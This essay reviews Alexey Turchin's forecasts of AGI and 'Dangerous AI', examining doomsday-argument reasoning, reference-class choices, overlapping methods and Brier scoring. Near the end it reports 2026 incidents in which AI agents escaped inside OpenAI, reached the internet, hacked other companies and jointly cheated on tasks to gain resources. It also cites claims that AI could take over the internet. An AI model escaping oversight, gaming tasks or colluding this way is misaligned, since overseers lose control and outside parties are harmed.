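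One reason is the growth in the number of researchers. Turchin argues that if there are ten times as many, the wait could be ten times shorter, or about seven years, which again gives 2025. Another reason is that few people in 1951 could have made this calculation. Anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's own position as an observer, dates from the physicist Brandon Carter's work in 1973, and Turchin estimates that interest in it doubles every 5 to 10 years. When a group grows like this, about half of everyone who will ever belong to it joins during the last doubling. A random member should therefore expect to be about one doubling from the end, which Turchin puts around 2030.

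Turchin had already tried this in a LessWrong post, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival* (2015), where the plain formula gave 2080. After allowing for the growth of AI research, he got a 50 per cent chance by 2020 and 95 per cent before 2035. AI did not arrive by 2020, but missing a 50 per cent date once is not strong evidence against a method. A more serious fault is that the method's dates keep moving. If a field doubles every five years, the formula always gives an even chance that the field will end in the next five. The plain formula's date recedes even faster, and using it in 2026 would give 2101 instead of 2085.

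In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom rejects Gott's version because it ignores whatever else we know. Someone who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not use its age to estimate how much longer it will last. Forecasters know a good deal about AI besides the age of the field, and once they use that knowledge, it is unclear whether the formula adds anything.

The formula also doesn't show how a process will end. A commenter on the 2015 post pointed out that Turchin's reasoning implied only that the exponential growth of AI research would stop by 2035, perhaps for lack of resources or because people found more exciting things to do. Turchin agreed and added human extinction as another possibility.

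In 2026, writing as avturchin, he used the formula to estimate the date of doom. He counted only observers who know about anthropic reasoning, who he said first appeared in 1970. Since that was 56 years earlier, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of doom by 2082. He added that this matches what people already expect from AI and other risks, so it provides little new information.

Critics object that the answer depends on the reference class, the group from which a person counts as a random sample. Turchin's 2018 draft *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, for example, gives an even chance of the end by 2043 if the class begins in 1993, when Gott published his argument. Counting academic articles about the argument instead gives 2049. Gott used the age of the human species and got a 95 per cent range of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years.

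Turchin replies that he can't be a random sample of animals or farmers, because they don't ask this question, so the natural reference class is people who do. He also thinks the choice of class matters less than it seems to. Counting all humans gives about a 5 per cent chance of extinction this century, and counting only people who know about anthropic reasoning gives about 50 per cent. He calls this a small difference for such a vague prediction.

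His choice of reference class is reasonable, but it weakens the link with catastrophe because, as he says in the draft, the class of people who worry about the doomsday argument could end if someone refuted the argument. A tenfold difference is also large, given that he proposes to act at a threshold of 5 or 10 per cent.

In 2026 Turchin thought it reasonable to give the doomsday argument 30 to 40 per cent credence. If the argument provides no evidence about the risk when it is wrong, its contribution to the chance of doom by 2082 is only 15 to 20 per cent.

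In the 2018 draft, Turchin had tried to derive his credence in the doomsday argument from the opinions of scholars. He counted 8 for the argument and 11 against, which gave 42 per cent, and then weighted them by how often other researchers cite them, which gave 74 per cent. The weighted figure is wrong because he divided the opponents' total score by 20 instead of 11. The correct figure is 62 per cent. He also listed Bostrom as a supporter, although Bostrom writes that he thinks the argument ultimately fails. Counting Bostrom as an opponent lowers the unweighted figure to 37 per cent, which is within the range Turchin gave in 2026.

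### Whether the methods are independent

Turchin calls his sources of evidence "partly independent" and treats their agreement as support for a date before 2030. He concedes that technological trends influence the polls, but the sources overlap much more than that. He uses the start of deep learning in 2012 in the nuclear analogy, in his version of Panov's rule and in the researcher estimate. The doomsday calculation also uses the growth in the number of researchers. If he has overestimated the importance of 2012, several of his dates are wrong for the same reason.

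The dates also refer to different things:

| Method | Date | What should happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Grace survey | 2025 | 10 per cent chance of human-level AI |
| Nuclear analogy | early 2020s | military-grade AI |
| Panov's rule, with Turchin's turning points | 2024 | infinitely fast change |
| Number of researchers | 2022–2027 | discovery of the crucial idea |
| Gott's formula | 2085 | even chance of AI |
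| Gott's formula, with more researchers | 2025 | even chance of AI |

A 50 per cent chance of AI by 2025 is a much stronger claim than a 10 per cent chance by 2030, so the first can't simply confirm the second. If Turchin trusted these methods, he should have raised his headline probability.

He also had a lot of freedom in choosing turning points, growth rates and reference classes. Other choices that his paper would allow give 2032 from Panov's rule, 2035 from the number of researchers and 2040 from the nuclear analogy. Given this freedom, it isn't surprising that several methods give dates in the same decade.

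Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) rely even more on such agreement. They put the probability of human-level AI by 2027 to 2029 close to one because those dates coincide with the singularity in the historical curves. But the curves have no term for AI, and the population data behind one of them end in 1958. Of these methods, only the surveys involved asking people about AI directly, and they provide most of the support for Turchin's 10 per cent.

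## How his dates moved and how they compare with events

### From the slides to the 2021 paper

Turchin was already warning about the near future when he spoke at a small conference called "Near-term AI safety". The LessWrong user turchin posted links to the talk and its slides in about the autumn of 2017. The slides put a near threshold in 2022 and a farther one in 2030. In his later paper, 2022 is the survey's 5 per cent date for AGI and 2030 is his own 10 per cent date for Dangerous AI.

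He wrote the first version of that paper at the end of 2018, and *Futures* published it the next year as *Assessing the Future Plausibility of Catastrophically Dangerous AI*. The reviewers advised him to remove concrete dates because the dates might encourage some governments to pursue AI. Turchin put them back in 2021, arguing that governments had already made their choices about AI and that other people had published similar forecasts. Leaving the dates out probably never helped much, since he thinks the major powers began competing over AI in 2017, a year before he wrote the first version.

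The 2021 text adds new material to the old draft without always marking it, so it is often unclear whether he had already forecast a given date in 2018. He says GPT-3 had convinced him that powerful general-purpose AI was possible, which favoured earlier dates, but a chip shortage had raised the price of computation and some of the earliest predictions had become "clearly not true". He concluded that the earliest date for Dangerous AI had "moved closer to 2025". This was probably a delay of about three years, since the failed predictions were for 2021 and 2022.

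Later in the paper he says his methods point to around 2025, give or take a few years, but he considers "before 2030" a more valid way to put it. So 2030 is partly the 2025 estimate with a safety margin added. He also warns against extending trends much further, because he expects a major technological surprise about once a decade that could speed AI up or slow it down.

The earliest date in a forecast tends to move later as years pass without AGI, even if forecasters learn nothing else. The Grace survey, counted from 2017, gives a 10 per cent chance of AGI by the start of 2025. Rescaling the probabilities at the start of 2022 to account for the years without AGI moves that date to the middle of 2029. The date moves four and a half years later over five years, although the survey's answers are the same. A forecaster who updates this way isn't being evasive, but someone who hears only the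 latest date may think the danger is always a few years off.

In 2021, Turchin estimated that self-improving AI was ten years away, which he also put as "closer to 2030", and wrote that the first types of Dangerous AI might appear in five years. He had in mind narrow AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons, and thought such AI could be more dangerous than a capable household robot.

| Year of forecast | Date | What the date marks |
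|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2022 and 2030 | near and farther thresholds in the slides |
| 2018 | 2024 | earliest robotic brain |
| 2021 | about 2025 | first few per cent of the probability of Dangerous AI |
| 2021 | about 2026 | first types of Dangerous AI may appear |
| 2021 | before 2030 | 10 per cent chance of Dangerous AI |
| 2021 | 2030 or 2031 | AI that improves itself without human help |
| 2026 | 2082 | even chance of doom from any cause |

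The near dates moved back by a few years between 2017 and 2021, while the 2030 date did not change. It is harder to tell how his level of alarm changed. On the colour scale that he and Denkenberger proposed in 2018, they rated AI red, the worst rating they gave any risk. In the 2021 paper, he rated the risk of Dangerous AI before 2030 yellow, the same colour as supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. The two ratings may be compatible, because the red one covers a century and the yellow one less than a decade.

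### Posts and comments since 2022

Between March 2023 and August 2025, avturchin published twenty posts on LessWrong. Judging by their titles, those on AI mostly concern how it might kill people or why it might not, rather than when it will arrive. In an April 2023 title, he says that scenarios in which AI kills everyone require robotic infrastructure but not necessarily nanotechnology. In an October 2024 title, he refers to three main arguments that AI will save humans and one "meta-argument".

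He had been interested in the second subject for years. In 2017 he was writing a message to "young AI", meant to persuade a future system that it had practical reasons to keep humans alive. He thought an AI might otherwise kill people for its own safety or to use their atoms. When a critic said the arguments were weak, Turchin agreed about most of them but hoped at least one would work. In a recent comment, he lists the message among projects he tried and failed to raise money for.

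These arguments affect the chance of catastrophe but not the date of AGI. For AI to kill everyone, it must first become able to, and then it or its users must do it. Turchin's 10 per cent is his probability of the first step. He gives no probability for the second in the 2021 paper, so readers can't work out his probability of an AI catastrophe before 2030, except that it should be lower than his probability of Dangerous AI.

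In November 2024 he and the economist James Miller published *Quantum Immortality*, a post about the idea that if every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, a person will always find themselves in a branch where they survive. As a hypothetical example, not a forecast, they imagine someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI was never so dangerous, and otherwise a 1 in 128 chance that humanity survives through extreme luck.

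By ordinary reasoning, this person has about a 10.7 per cent chance of surviving, nearly all of it from the cases where AI is safe. If the person is certain to survive anyway, they should apparently become about 93 per cent confident that AI is safe, without having learned anything about AI. Miller and Turchin find this hard to accept, and suggest that the person might instead expect to see lucky events that delay AI, such as a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips. They admit they haven't proved that this could work.

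Both of them think quantum immortality has a high chance of being true, which complicates any probability of doom they might give. Someone who holds this view can expect to survive personally and still think almost everyone else will die in most branches. Governments and safety researchers need the probability of doom for everyone else, which the post doesn't include. It also doesn't date the arrival of AGI.

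By 2026 Turchin had come to expect a "relatively long period" between AGI and superintelligence, in which bad actors would use AI in wars. He argues for this from the fact that we see no signs of other civilisations. If intelligent life is common, something must stop most civilisations before they spread through space, and one form of the doomsday argument implies that this happens at about our stage or later. Turchin concludes that the obstacle must be AI that can destroy a civilisation but falls short of superintelligence. He doesn't explain why he rules out superintelligence, but the usual reason is that a superintelligence that had killed its creators could spread through space itself, and we might then see signs of it.

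He doesn't say how many years "relatively long" means, and no number follows from his argument. The argument also depends on several disputed assumptions, including that the obstacle is still ahead of us. But the conclusion fits what he wrote in 2021, when he feared a war between states with powerful AI more than a sudden takeover, and thought AI might take years to go from slightly below human level to above it.

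Other forecasters expect a much shorter gap. The AI Futures Project, which regularly forecasts AI progress, updated its estimates in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods, including a simple model by Tom Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep improving through better software alone. If that is right, there would be little time for the wars Turchin expects.

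### AGI, Dangerous AI and catastrophe in December 2026

If AGI means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at about human level, there is a good case that it already exists, at least for work done on a computer, though this depends on how many tasks "most" must cover. AI now contributes noticeably to its own development. Lifland and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. They take this to mean a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone.

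The AI Futures Project uses a stricter definition, under which AGI has not arrived. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) defined it as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By November, Lifland and colleagues gave this a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. They also thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define that milestone as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Unlike either milestone, Turchin's breakfast test includes a physical requirement, so a system could reach both and still fail his test.

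Turchin's forecasts of dangerous AI are harder to judge because he defines the term inconsistently. One definition is AI powerful enough to create a global catastrophic risk. Another is AI that speeds up the creation of weapons of mass destruction by several orders of magnitude, "making global catastrophe almost inevitable". A system could easily meet the first definition without meeting the second.

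The strongest evidence that AI has met the weaker definition is its hacking ability, since Turchin lists cyberweapons among the weapons that Dangerous AI could accelerate. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that Anthropic had found by March that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. The company then started a project to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. But a computer attack would have to disable much vital equipment to threaten everyone's life, and skill at hacking is weak evidence of how much AI would help someone make a biological weapon.

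The summer's incidents at OpenAI are closer to his idea of an independent agent. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that AI agents broke loose inside the company in May, soon reached the internet, and hacked other companies in July. Groups of them worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources. Turchin counts a system as this form of Dangerous AI if it can act entirely on its own and win most real conflicts with people. The agents came fairly close to meeting the first condition but failed the second, because each group came to an end and another had to start again.

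Turchin's reaction was mixed. He thought that "dormant seeds" of rogue agents might survive. He also predicted that companies like OpenAI would earn much of their income by selling protection against escaped AI, and that they could outperform the escaped AI because they would have better models and more computing power. His main worry about this protection was that the systems providing it might be compromised. If defenders keep their advantage, causing a catastrophe could become harder as AI improves, contrary to what he argued in 2021.

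Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the defenders' advantage may not last. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Amodei wrote in September that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. A system that did so against determined opposition would probably qualify as Dangerous AI, and on his timeline it would arrive well before 2030.

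Turchin's remaining form, a state that combines AI with surveillance, planning and nuclear weapons, is the hardest for outsiders to judge. Governments keep such systems secret, and he expects the danger to come from a gradual drift away from human interests, which might happen without any single noticeable event. Overall, AI in December 2026 meets parts of his definition, but the public evidence doesn't show that it could cause a global catastrophe.

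No global catastrophe has occurred, but this is weak evidence about the other two questions. Turchin expected that if powerful AI became widely available, its many users would eventually put it to every possible use. The delay between Dangerous AI and a catastrophe would then depend on how many people could use the AI and how well others could stop them, and his forecast covers neither.

Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Turchin had given about the same probability in 2021 for a much weaker claim, that AI able to cause a catastrophe would exist before 2030.

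The closest thing to Hubinger's estimate in Turchin's recent writing is the doomsday calculation behind the date of 2082. Applied to the next ten years, the same formula gives a 15 per cent chance of doom. Turchin gives the argument 30 to 40 per cent credence, so it contributes about 5 or 6 percentage points to the probability of doom from any cause. This suggests less alarm about the coming decade than Hubinger's estimate does. But Turchin doesn't make this calculation, and he may have other reasons to expect a catastrophe.

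Franzen is more worried that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others than that AI will kill everyone. In 2026 Turchin made a similar comment about bad actors and wars, although he thinks such wars could end civilisation.

### Scoring a 10 per cent forecast

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability that someone gave and what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. For a 10 per cent forecast:

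- if the event happens, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81;
- if it doesn't happen, the score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

If there is no Dangerous AI by 2030, Turchin will get a nearly perfect score, even though many people will remember him for warning about 2030. If there is, he will do much worse than someone who always says 50 per cent, who scores 0.25 either way.

Neither result would tell us much about whether 10 per cent was right. Suppose a rival forecaster had said 25 per cent. If the event happened, that would favour the rival by 2.5 to 1, which is moderate evidence. If it didn't, that would favour Turchin by only 1.2 to 1 (0.90 to 0.75). Even ten independent forecasts might not show whether 10 per cent was right, because if each event really had a 10 per cent chance, there would be about a 35 per cent chance that none of them happened. Turchin doesn't have ten independent forecasts, because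 most of his dates depend on the same few trends.

A surprising outcome can be good evidence against a model when another explanation fits the outcome much better. Even the most aggressive forecast that Lifland and colleagues held less than three months before their update gave under a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. When METR's estimate implied that it was, they looked for mistakes in their model rather than blaming bad luck, and moved their dates earlier.

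Other forecasters have taken a greater risk of being wrong than Turchin. His paper cites Shakirov, who extended trends in neural networks and estimated in 2017 that AGI had a 70 per cent chance of arriving before 2027. Whether it does depends on which definition of AGI one accepts.

| Forecast | Chance given | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI before 2030 (Turchin) | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
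| Human-level AI by 2030 (Grace survey) | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| AGI before 2031 (Metaculus in 2021) | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| AGI before 2027 (Shakirov) | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| AI better than top experts before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) | 35–65% | 0.42–0.12 | 0.12–0.42 |

The scores cannot be used to rank the forecasts, because the events and deadlines differ, but the table shows that Turchin's headline number was lower than the Grace survey and Metaculus figures he cited in support of it. This is odd, because on his own assumptions Dangerous AI should be at least as likely as AGI by any given date. Cotra was more cautious in one respect, since her own estimate was that the probability of transformative AI would reach 10 per cent between 2031 and 2036.

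The wording of his claim may explain the low number. Turchin chose 10 per cent as his threshold and then argued that the probability would reach it some time before 2030. Strictly, this means the chance by 2030 is at least 10 per cent, so it could be 15 or 30. On that reading, 0.81 is the worst score he could get if Dangerous AI arrives, and we can't calculate his actual score because he never gave the probability for 2030 itself.

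If the AI Futures Project's November estimates are roughly right, Turchin's 10 per cent was too low. They give an even chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028, which would leave two more years for Dangerous AI to arrive before his deadline. He would then lose points for being too cautious, although most readers in 2021 would probably have called him an alarmist.

Someone would have to decide whether Dangerous AI exists before scoring Turchin. A judge who counted the OpenAI agents as Dangerous AI could give him a score of 0.81 today. Another who wanted proof that an AI could kill everyone might give him 0.01 in 2030, even if such an AI had existed for years. Turchin could have avoided this problem by naming a test in advance, as he did for the robotic brain.
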